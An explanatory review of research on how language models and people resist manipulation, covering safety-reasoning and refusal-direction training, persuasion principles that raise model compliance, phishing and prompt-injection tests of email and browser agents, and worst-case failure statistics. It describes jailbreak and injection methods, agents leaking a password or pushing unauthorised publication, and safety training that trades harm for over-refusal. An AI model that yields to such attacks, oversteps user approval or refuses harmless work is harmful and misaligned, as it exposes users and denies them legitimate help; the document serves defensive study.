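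The student models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. In many of these cases, the same model answered the same prompt safely in more than half of eight samples. An attacker who can repeat a prompt is therefore more likely to get an unsafe answer than one who can try only once.

Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe answers to the students' behaviour before the safety training. A student's activations were closer to those of its original version at the end of an unsafe answer than at the end of a safe one. To choose the safest of eight answers, the researchers therefore picked the one whose activations were least like the original's. On average, this cut attack success by 28% to 35% across the three tests, compared with sampling a single answer. It also lowered scores by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test.

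The selection method still helped after the students had gone through reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the old behaviour. The choice of teacher also mattered, but a larger teacher did not always produce a safer student. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its general ability after learning from a very small teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters.

These results suggest that a model can learn to write safety reasoning and still keep its earlier tendencies. They are weaker evidence about the largest models, which companies train with far more reinforcement learning and without relying on a teacher so different from the model being trained.

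### Does the reasoning change the decision?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that open reasoning models often settle on refusing or complying before they write any visible reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on four models' activations at the first reasoning token, and it predicted the final decision with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%.

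The reasoning that followed an early decision seldom changed it, though an early decision is not always bad, since many requests are easy to judge. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several final answers, the answers mostly agreed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. The reasoning sometimes appeared to reverse the decision, but about three-quarters of these reversals came when the final answer was already almost certain.

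Ri and colleagues also tested six methods that train models to reason about safety. They used 2,500 harmful requests from difficult tests and 2,885 harmless ones. The table shows results for three of these methods on two models, with d′ and C calculated from the published rates. STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples of reasoning based on a written policy, ThinkSafe uses safe reasoning the model wrote itself, and RAPO favours reasoning whose depth matches the risk of the request.

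| Model and training | Harmful requests complied with | Harmless requests refused | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 | −0.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 0.47 | 0.81 |
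| GPT-OSS-20B, ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 0.83 | −0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO | 44.0% | 67.5% | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Training on STAR-1 more than halved Qwen's compliance with harmful requests, but d′, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, fell slightly. Qwen complied less because it had become much more inclined to refuse requests in general. On GPT-OSS-20B, which already refused readily, the same training moved C, the measure of that inclination, in the opposite direction and made the model more compliant. RAPO raised d′ the most for Qwen, but it left GPT-OSS-20B refusing harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

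Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly trade harmful compliance for over-refusal. The d′ figures largely support this conclusion, since d′ rose in only five of 18 combinations of model and method across Qwen, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning. ThinkSafe is the exception, with three of the five increases, though its gains were small, between 0.07 and 0.20. Training a model on its own reasoning may disturb its existing abilities less than training it on reasoning from another source.

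Inserting a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning, with no extra training, had equally mixed effects. It raised Qwen's d′ from 0.43 to 0.63 but lowered Phi-4-Reasoning's from 0.36 to −0.11.

Wang and colleagues reported much better results from training models to reason, but the two studies started with different models. Wang and colleagues trained models that had no earlier safety training and compared them with models trained on direct refusals, while Ri and colleagues added safety training to models that could already reason. Training models to reason may therefore work well for teaching refusals initially but poorly for repairing them later.

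### Hiding the warning sign during training

A different approach disturbs the model's activations during training, so that it learns to refuse even when its usual signal of harm is missing. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) builds on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found.

They first checked whether jailbreaks interfere with this direction. In three open models, four kinds of attack all shifted the activations away from the refusal side. When the researchers restored the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. This result supports the idea that different jailbreaks share a final step.

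To imitate an attack, the researchers removed the direction from the model's activations:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

In this formula, h is the model's activations, r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, and h · r̂ measures how far the activations point along that direction. During training, the researchers removed the direction from the activations for a random subset of harmful requests and still trained the model to refuse them. The model therefore had to learn to use other signs of harm. Because the direction moves as the model changes, the researchers recalculated it every four steps.

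The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers did not need to run jailbreaks during training. They compared the resulting model with one given ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table averages the success rates of four attacks: an automated search for text to add to a request, a method that creates new prompts from successful ones, a set of jailbreaks written by people, and PAIR.

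| Model | Extra training | Average attack success | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 16.6% | 2.8% | 65.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals | 16.5% | 3.6% | 65.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusals with the direction removed | 7.8% | 2.4% | 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 70.9% | 7.6% | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals | 41.6% | 11.6% | 58.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Refusals with the direction removed | 18.4% | 11.6% | 58.2 |
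| Gemma 7B | None | 34.8% | 10.8% | 52.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusals | 26.5% | 11.6% | 52.4 |
| Gemma 7B | Refusals with the direction removed | 9.2% | 11.3% | 52.4 |

Ordinary refusal training did almost nothing for Llama 3, which already had safety training. Compared with training on refusals alone, removing the direction cut the attack success rate by about half or more in all three models. It hardly changed how many harmless requests they refused, so the improvement corresponds to an increase in d′ of 0.6 to 0.7. This is the clearest sign so far that a training method can make models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones under attack without making them more likely to refuse overall.

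The over-refusal test may make the method look better than it is, though. Its 100 requests came from the same collection as the 150 in the training set, so the models had been trained on very similar requests. The gains were also uneven. For Gemma, removing the direction gave no extra protection against human-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 9.9% of the time with either kind of training.

Yu and colleagues also examined attacks that still worked on Llama 3. Many of these led the model to answer in another language or in very informal English. The researchers had calculated the refusal direction from requests that looked quite different, and they suggest using more varied requests. So a method that never trains on jailbreaks can still depend on its training examples.

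The main practical advantage of Yu and colleagues' method is that it needs less computation. An earlier method, used to train R2D2, searches for new attacks throughout training and needs about 1,700 times as much. Two other methods that disturb a model's internals need about ten times as much. On Llama 3, both resisted the automated search slightly better than Yu and colleagues' method but did worse against PAIR.

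Such methods seem to change how a model represents an attack. In plots by Wang and colleagues, two models trained with internal interventions represented all the tested attacks separately from helpful requests, while the model trained on direct refusals did not.

### Imagining other ways to fail

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a way to simulate many kinds of internal failure, whereas removing a single direction prepares a model for one. Training starts from the model's activations on harmful requests that it refuses. An algorithm then looks for directions that would move those activations into a jailbroken state, without using any examples of jailbreaks.

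A second system learns to push the simulated states back towards refusal while leaving activations for harmless requests unchanged. The two steps alternate, so the second system keeps training on new simulated failures. When the model is in use, the second system corrects the model's activations as it answers, so the model's weights don't need to change.

With the defence, most attack success rates were below 5% in tests on three models and six well-known families of jailbreak. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the internal changes that real jailbreaks cause, which helps explain why the defence worked on attacks it had not been trained against.

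The evidence about coverage is useful because it tests the method's central assumption, but results on six known attack families can't show what share of future attacks the simulation covers. The success rates alone also don't show whether d′ rose. A defence that pushes activations towards refusal could also lower C, particularly for harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

### Training on 15 plain requests

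*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a defence needs examples of jailbreaks. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to turn about 20% of the attention heads up or down while the model reads a prompt. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes the current one.

Each selected head multiplies its output by

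α = exp[λ tanh(q · w / √d + b)]

where q represents what the head is currently looking for, d is the length of q, and training sets w and b. The researchers set λ to the natural logarithm of 5. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the method can reduce a head's output to a fifth or increase it fivefold. A value of 1 leaves it unchanged. Training chooses the heads and the adjustments together, which worked better than choosing the heads first (96.6% of attacks rejected, compared with 92.7%).

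The researchers trained the method on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. They paired the harmful requests with the kind of refusals the original model already gave, and the harmless ones with its own answers. They then tested five chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,115 new harmful prompts. The table shows the averages.

| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, refused | Ordinary requests answered |
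|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 8.6% | 99.1% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 10.3% | 98.5% |
| 15 jailbreaks written by people | 98.3% | 11.1% | 97.0% |
| 15 jailbreaks from automated search | 97.2% | 11.4% | 98.0% |
| Five of each | 96.6% | 10.1% | 97.7% |

Training on plain requests worked about as well as training on the mixture. The 96.4% includes new plain requests, which the researchers counted as one of nine kinds of attack. Without them, the trained models rejected 96.1% of jailbreaks, up from 68.8% for the original models. Training on jailbreaks written by people worked better, roughly halving the remaining failures, but the models also refused harmless requests slightly more often.

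The result suggests that these models already had most of what they needed to recognise disguised harm. Wang and colleagues drew the same conclusion from repeated sampling. But their own models were still vulnerable to unfamiliar styles after training on direct refusals of 5,000 plain requests, so more plain examples alone can't explain the difference.

One likely reason is that Obidov and colleagues made small adjustments to chat models that could already refuse, while Wang and colleagues taught refusal from scratch. How much of the model the training could change also mattered. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 30 examples, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. The Llama 3.1 model trained this way refused nearly 99% of both harmful prompts and harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so its d′ was about zero.

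The 96% average is also weaker evidence about an entirely new style of attack than the number of attacks suggests, because six of the eight kinds of jailbreak came from related methods that search automatically for text to add to a request. Wang and colleagues used persuasion, the past tense and a pretended cipher, which disguise what the user wants in more varied ways.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

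Training on plain requests seems to have made the models better at telling attacks from harmless requests, as well as more cautious. Averaged across models, d′ rose from 2.07 to 3.20 and C fell from 0.41 to −0.31. The models refused 10% of the harmless requests, but if they had only become more cautious, with d′ still at 2.07, they would have had to refuse about 40% of them to reject 96% of the attacks.

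These figures have a weakness that also affects the results of Yu and colleagues. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, but the harmless requests were plain. A model that had merely learned to refuse strange text would do well on both tests, because it would refuse the jailbreaks and answer the harmless requests. To rule this out, testers would have to disguise harmless requests in the same way, as Neuwinger and colleagues did. If the trained models refused about 40% of those, and the original models still refused only 9%, the gain in d′ would disappear.

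### When the attacker can adapt

Obidov and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on models trained only on plain requests. They reran the automated search directly against the defended models and had PAIR rewrite its prompts based on the models' answers.

| Attack | Original models | Defended, earlier test | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
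| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

Adapting the two attacks nearly tripled the defence's average failure rate across the five models, from 5.3% to 14.8%. But about three-quarters of the improvement over the original models remained. Two rival defences did worse, rejecting an average of 79% and 66% of attacks.

Results varied widely by model, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek 7B had rejected 93% of prompts from the automated search in the earlier test, but only 71% when the search ran against the defended model. Gemma 3 27B rejected 97% both times. The same small set of training examples can therefore leave one model much more vulnerable than another to attacks tailored to the defended model.

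Both adaptive attacks were existing methods applied to a new target. Someone who understood how AttentionSwitch chooses and adjusts the heads might design a more effective attack, so 85% is better treated as an upper estimate of the models' resistance to a determined attacker.

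## Do people and models fall for the same manipulation?

Several appeals that studies have found to sway people, such as reminding someone of an earlier agreement, also make language models more compliant. But a technique with a small, consistent effect on people can greatly increase compliance in some models and reduce it in others. AI agents that read email, the closest equivalent to an employee with an inbox, catch crude phishing easily but can miss phishing messages that look like ordinary work.

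### Classic persuasion, tried on models

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, tested them on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers chose two requests that the model usually refused, one to insult the user and one to explain how to make a restricted drug. For each principle and request, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a similar control prompt that did not, then ran each prompt 1,000 times. Across the 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 33% to 72%. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for drugs.

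*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) was a later, larger study. It tested three newer models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) on requests about six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% without a persuasion principle to 51.3% with one. The table shows the rates without and with each principle.

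| Principle | What it relies on | GPT-4o mini, insults | Three newer models, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | Consistency with earlier actions | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
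| Social proof | What others do | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Every persuasion principle still raised compliance in all three newer models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them, but reasoning did not make them immune.

The overall increase was less than half as large as in 2025. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to the earlier model, which was smaller and did not reason, and to the easier insult request. The insult request can't explain much of the difference, because compliance with the drug requests also rose by 38 points in 2025. Better resistance in the newer models is a plausible explanation, but the substances and prompt wording also changed.

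Wording alone had a large effect. The control prompts asked the same models about the same six substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a gap slightly wider than the effect of the strongest principle. The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. The results therefore show that persuasion can change a model's response in borderline cases, but they are weak evidence about requests that a model refuses firmly.

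### A technique that backfires on some models

Results from people and models can be put on the same scale for one other technique, door-in-the-face, in which the persuader makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. Later meta-analyses found a much smaller effect, with an odds ratio of 1.46.

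Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine models, using 60 requests for a negative opinion about a real institution. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the smaller requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger version (odds ratio about 4.6). Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% (odds ratio about 0.05). Three other Anthropic models became more compliant, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol became less so.

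The nine models included all three from the 2026 persuasion study. Cialdini's seven principles had raised compliance in all three, but the door-in-the-face technique lowered it in Haiku 4.5 and made no significant difference in the other two. So the success of one kind of persuasion on a model is weak evidence that another kind will work.

Models can respond differently from one another and still resemble people in some ways. An average over many people can hide some on whom the technique backfires, and extreme opening requests have backfired in human experiments too. The technique also isn't a general jailbreak. When Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public safety tests, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often.

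### Agents with an inbox

In the persuasion experiments, the person making the request was also the one doing the persuading. An agent that handles a user's email is more like an employee, because the deceptive message comes from someone other than the user.

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes tests of eight models in 30 simulated workplace situations. A user asked for something routine, such as a summary of the inbox, and the danger was in the messages. Average safety scores ranged from 35% to 92%, and every model made critical mistakes such as giving away a password. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, typed the user's real password into a fake login page and only then explained that the address was fake. Similarly, the employees Lain and colleagues interviewed knew the standard advice and clicked anyway.

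1Password, which sells a password manager, then gave each model 1,200 words of security guidance, which included working out who controls a web address before opening it and reading a document before forwarding it. Scores rose to between 95% and 99%, and critical failures across all runs fell from 287 to 10. No lesson for employees has produced a comparable improvement in a large trial. A model processes the whole text every time, whereas the typical employee in San Diego left the lesson page within ten seconds.

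The result may overstate how well the guidance works, because the same company wrote both the guidance and the test. Some of the rules closely fit particular test scenarios, although the guidance doesn't mention those scenarios. Meller also gives no false-alarm rate for harmless messages, so the models may have become more likely to treat any message as suspicious.

Messages adapted to the agent are a harder test. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) first gave six agents phishing emails from public collections, some about 20 years old, and the agents caught them all. The researchers then had a language model write new emails and repeatedly revised its instructions based on what each agent missed. Of 180 such emails, the agents missed 51 and complied with 21, for example by drafting a reply that gave away a secret.

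Failure rates varied widely between agents. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email, including those developed against the other five agents. But when the researchers combined what they had learned into one set of writing instructions and tested the resulting emails on nine more agents, four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%.

Emails that seemed to continue existing work were the most likely to get through, while open appeals to authority or urgency tended to make an email easier to detect. With the combined instructions, GPT-5.4 missed 75% of the emails. When the researchers replaced the appeal to existing work with authority and urgency, the model missed none. Each of these tests seems to have used only about a dozen phishing emails, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the change is large.

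Employees and agents both seem most vulnerable to messages that fit their normal work. At UC San Diego Health, untrained staff fell for messages about a dress code or holiday policy far more often than for warnings about a stolen password or suspended account.

That finding appears to conflict with the persuasion experiments, in which appeals to authority and scarcity made models more compliant. The difference in setting probably explains this. Models are trained on a great deal of security advice, which has long listed urgent demands from strangers as a warning sign but doesn't flag the same appeal when a user makes it to a model.

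Commitment is the best candidate for a weakness that people and models share, because it had large effects in several settings. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had one agent prepare a briefing with help from another. The helper then asked for something the user had not approved, such as publication. When the helper also reminded the first agent that it had already agreed to work together, unauthorised requests for action rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The agreement and the request were the same in both conditions, so the reminder alone made the difference.

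Boots tested a very small model, Qwen3-4B, on only two tasks. The cause may also differ between people and models. People want to appear consistent, but a model may just continue a pattern of cooperation already in the text. Jordan's results fit this explanation only in part, because answering one harmless factual question first made all nine models less likely to give the opinion.

### Hidden instructions

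An attacker can also skip persuasion and put commands in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Developers call this prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

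Newer models resist attacks better. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the public contest, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Training explains some of this progress, and two experiments show how well it carries over to attacks it didn't cover. *ToolHazard* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on three attack strategies and tested it on three others. The success rate of the unfamiliar attacks fell from 37.2% to 26.9%. Training on all six strategies lowered it to 25.5%, so training on only three achieved about 87% of that reduction. But the reduction was modest, and more than a quarter of the attacks still worked.

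Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, achieved much more by changing both the training attacks and the training goal. For each example, an automated attacker made 240 attempts to find a hidden instruction that the model would obey, and the researchers trained the model against the best one. Ordinary preference training also keeps a model close to its original version so that it stays useful. But the original version obeys hidden instructions, so this pulls the model back towards the behaviour that the researchers want to remove. They used a different target:

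P_target(answer | document with hidden instruction) = P_original(answer | clean document)

The model should answer as its original version would have without the hidden instruction. The researchers ran the full attack search on a smaller model and reused the resulting examples to train Qwen3.6-27B. They compared it with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. The table shows attack success rates.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
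|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Evolving search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Branching search, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Evolving search on agent tasks, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The earlier defence did nearly as well as the new one against fixed attacks, but it was almost useless against a persistent opponent using adaptive attacks. SecPO's training included none of the three adaptive methods, although two of them are searches similar to the one it did include. Protection also extended to agent tasks, which the training did not include, and the model did about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary work.

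This is stronger evidence of transfer than any phishing trial has produced, but the model had an easier task than an employee. Chen and colleagues assume that the system labels untrusted text, so the model can learn to ignore any instructions inside it without deciding whether a request is honest. In a separate set of agent tasks, attacks that resembled the user's task succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.6% for all attacks.

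### The developers' comparison with social engineering

Developers compare prompt injection to deceiving people. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a kind of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so a sensible employer limits how much the worker can refund. Similarly, if ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block it or ask the user to confirm. A real attack from 2025 shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on detection alone. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, and it worked in half of OpenAI's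 tests.

The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. The comparison is a reasonable basis for limiting what agents can do, but it leaves out several differences between employees and models that matter for predicting how well training will work.

One difference is who the deceiver is. An employee who suspects a stranger's email can delete it and lose little. A jailbreaker is usually the user, whom the model's developers have trained it to help, and who can supply most of what the model knows about the situation. The phishing evidence therefore makes jailbreaks look easier to defend against than they are. It makes hidden instructions look harder to defend against than they are, because a developer can train a model to follow no instructions in a labelled document, while no employer can tell staff to ignore every request in their inbox. Phishing aimed at email agents lies in between,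 since a useful agent has to act on some requests from outside.

Employees can also ignore their training, as most of those in San Diego did, whereas every training example can change a model's weights. The human evidence therefore understates how well training can work for models, but perhaps only slightly, since compulsory training brought no clear benefit at the financial technology firm. A model can also learn a shortcut from its training, such as refusing only requests that look like the training examples.

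Attackers can rehearse more on a model than on a person. A phisher who sends the same employee hundreds of drafts will soon attract attention, but an attacker can test as many as they like on a private copy of an open model. With a commercial model, they can practise through the company's service until someone stops them. Human click rates come from one attempt per message, so they underestimate how often a sustained attack on a model would succeed.

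In the public contest, successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, even against the most resistant models. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. They succeeded in 35%, so the model resisted attacks much more firmly in some scenarios than in others.

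Defenders can also rehearse, which offsets part of this advantage. They can run thousands of simulated attacks a day against a model, which no employer could do with its staff. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find new hidden instructions, then retrains its browser agent to resist them. Anthropic tests its own browser agent against an attacker that tries many combinations of known techniques.

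The effect of having many identical copies of a model depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a phisher emails 1,000 employees who each have a 2% chance of clicking. About 20 will click, and at least one almost certainly will. If the phisher instead emails 1,000 copies of an agent that reliably recognises the message, none will fall for it. Human click rates therefore overstate the risk from such agents when an attacker needs only one way into an organisation.

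A message that beats one copy of a model will probably beat many others, so there is less reason for optimism when an attacker profits from every victim. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Bots Take the Bait* that a single deceptive web page could cause thousands of identical failures. Their pages deceived five agent programs running GPT-4o, a much older model, in 67.5% of tests on average.

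An attack that succeeds once won't work every time, even on an identical copy of the model, because a model's output is partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Using a mixture of models gives limited protection. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model tested, with success rates from 44% to 81%.

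An employee who is unsure about a message can phone the supposed sender or ask a colleague. A chat model usually has to answer from the conversation alone, so evidence from people is too optimistic a guide to models wherever people rely on such checks. Developers can give agents similar protection by asking the user to confirm risky actions or by keeping a record of permissions that no message can change. In the experiment by Boots, such a record could stop an agent from publishing a briefing even after another agent had persuaded it to try.

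## What would a disposition that holds under attack look like?

A robust disposition to resist manipulation holds over a range of inputs, including the ones an attacker would choose. A claim of robustness has to state that range, because nobody resists all manipulation. For example, an employee who is hard to fool by email may still be easy to fool by phone.

For models, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) suggests a way to state the range over which a disposition should hold. It describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which rewording a harmful request moves the model away from refusing even though the intent is the same. A model with a robust disposition would make the same decision about a request in every wording that keeps its intent. The paper's method trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it already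 responds to the plain one. But the test uses new requests in the same format as the 100 training pairs, so it covers only a familiar kind of disguise.

A robust model also has to answer harmless requests in the same disguises, so d′ has to stay high on the inputs an attacker would pick.

Philosophers distinguish having a disposition from showing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but the foam masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped. Similarly, filters can mask a model's tendency to comply, as they did for the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a jailbreak can mask a tendency to refuse. A disposition that holds under attack therefore has to be both present and hard to mask.

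### Average and worst case

Let f(x) be the probability that a person or model fails on input x, and P(x) the probability that x turns up in a test. The average and worst-case failure rates are

A = Σ P(x) f(x)

W = max f(x)

W can never be lower than A, but it can be far higher. Suppose a model always refuses 999 of 1,000 harmful prompts and always complies with the other one. Its average failure rate (A) is 0.1%, but its worst-case rate (W) is 100%, and an attacker who finds the prompt that works can use it again and again.

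Random testing is also a poor way to find the worst case. If ten prompts in a million always succeed, a tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. The highest failure rate in any test is therefore a lower limit on the worst case.

At UC San Diego Health, between 1.8% and 30.8% of recipients fell for each of the ten phishing messages, with an average of about 12%. An attacker who knew which message worked best could have expected about two and a half times the average success rate. The worst case may be well above 30.8%, because the messages came from a supplier's template library and weren't tailored to individual employees.

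### How many people click in the end?

Repeated attempts narrow the gap between the average and the worst case, because each one gives the attacker another chance. If every employee in San Diego had the same 12% chance of failing each monthly test, regardless of earlier results, the share who failed at least once in eight tests would be

1 − (1 − 0.12)^8 = 1 − 0.88^8 ≈ 64%

The table compares this calculation with the figures that Ho and colleagues report for all 19,789 employees, trained and untrained.

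| Number of failures | Expected if everyone had the same 12% chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 56% |
| At least two | 25% | 25.9% |
| At least three | 6% | 9.8% |
| At least four | 1% | 3.5% |

Fewer people failed than expected, and more people failed repeatedly, so some employees were more likely to fail than others. A similar result would occur if 65% of staff had a 5% chance of failing each test and the rest had a 25% chance. The average failure rate would still be 12%, but only 53% of staff would fail at least once over eight tests. Not everyone received all eight messages, and some messages were harder to spot than others, but allowing for both only raises the expected share who fail at least once from 64% to about 65%.

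Despite these differences, no large group of people was immune. The share who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven messages clicked on the eighth. Even passing all eight tests is weak evidence of immunity, since someone with a 5% chance of failing each test has a 66% chance of passing them all.

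### The same sum for a model

If a model fails 1% of the time, the same sum gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts. But a 1% average can hide very different patterns, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain. They analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests, using data from versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the average success rate after k attempts is

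1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

The chance that a model keeps refusing any single request shrinks exponentially with more attempts. Averaged over all requests, that chance usually falls much more slowly, because a few requests that very rarely succeed account for most of the remaining refusals. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed.

The table shows three imaginary models that each comply with 1% of single attempts.

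| How the failures are spread | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Chances range evenly from 0 to 2% | 57% | 95% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

An average failure rate therefore can't predict what a persistent attacker will achieve. Testers need to repeat each request and report the results separately.

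Attempts on one model are not independent, partly because attackers learn from its answers and identical copies share its weaknesses. Attempts at the same request also share a chance of success, so a refusal is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. The usual formula, which assumes independence, can therefore overstate how often blind repetition succeeds and understate how often a skilled attacker does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates luck from skill by sending 50 requests repeatedly in their original wording, at the software's default level of randomness, so that any success comes from repetition alone.

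### Four readings of the evidence

The evidence about people and models has at least four possible explanations. Each one rules out certain results, so experiments can test it.

| Reading | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training teaches people and models to recognise particular cues | Training raises d′ as much for unfamiliar tricks as for familiar ones |
| Training teaches a general skill that people and models don't always use | Prompting them to use the skill, without giving new information, makes no difference |
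| Resistance is mostly a stable trait that training barely moves | Training changes failure rates by a large amount, and the change lasts |
| Robustness belongs to the whole system of filters, reporting and limits on access | Attacks that beat the person or model get past the other safeguards just as often |

Cue learning explains many of the failures of refusal training, such as R2D2's weakness to past-tense requests after training against automated search. It explains some of the successes less well. Obidov and colleagues trained models on 15 plain requests, and those models rejected most jailbreaks. If tests showed that they still answered harmless requests disguised in the same ways, that would come close to refuting the cue-learning explanation.

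The phishing trials are less informative about cues. The small benefit in San Diego carried over to new messages, so the lessons taught something more general than one story. Hydari and colleagues found a link between shared cues and repeat clicking, but it may not reflect what the lessons taught.

The evidence that a skill is present but unused is stronger for people than for models. At the Swiss company, employees who knew the advice still clicked, and a warning email worked about as well as a lesson, though the email's threat of compulsory training may have mattered more than its reminder. Models also sometimes fail to apply what they have learned, but the safety reminder that Ri and colleagues tested helped one model and hurt another.

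The repeat clickers in San Diego support the idea of a stable trait. So does an earlier study of an American healthcare system by Gordon and others, which Ho and colleagues describe. Employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years had to take an intensive course, and they still failed more often than their colleagues in the next five simulations. The study did not compare them with equally susceptible people who took no course, so the course may still have helped them.

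A trait can't fully explain why people fall for phishing, because the failure rate varied so much with the message. For models, the evidence largely refutes the trait explanation. Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals, and a few safety examples can restore them, so the trait is stable only while the weights stay the same.

### When the protection comes from the system

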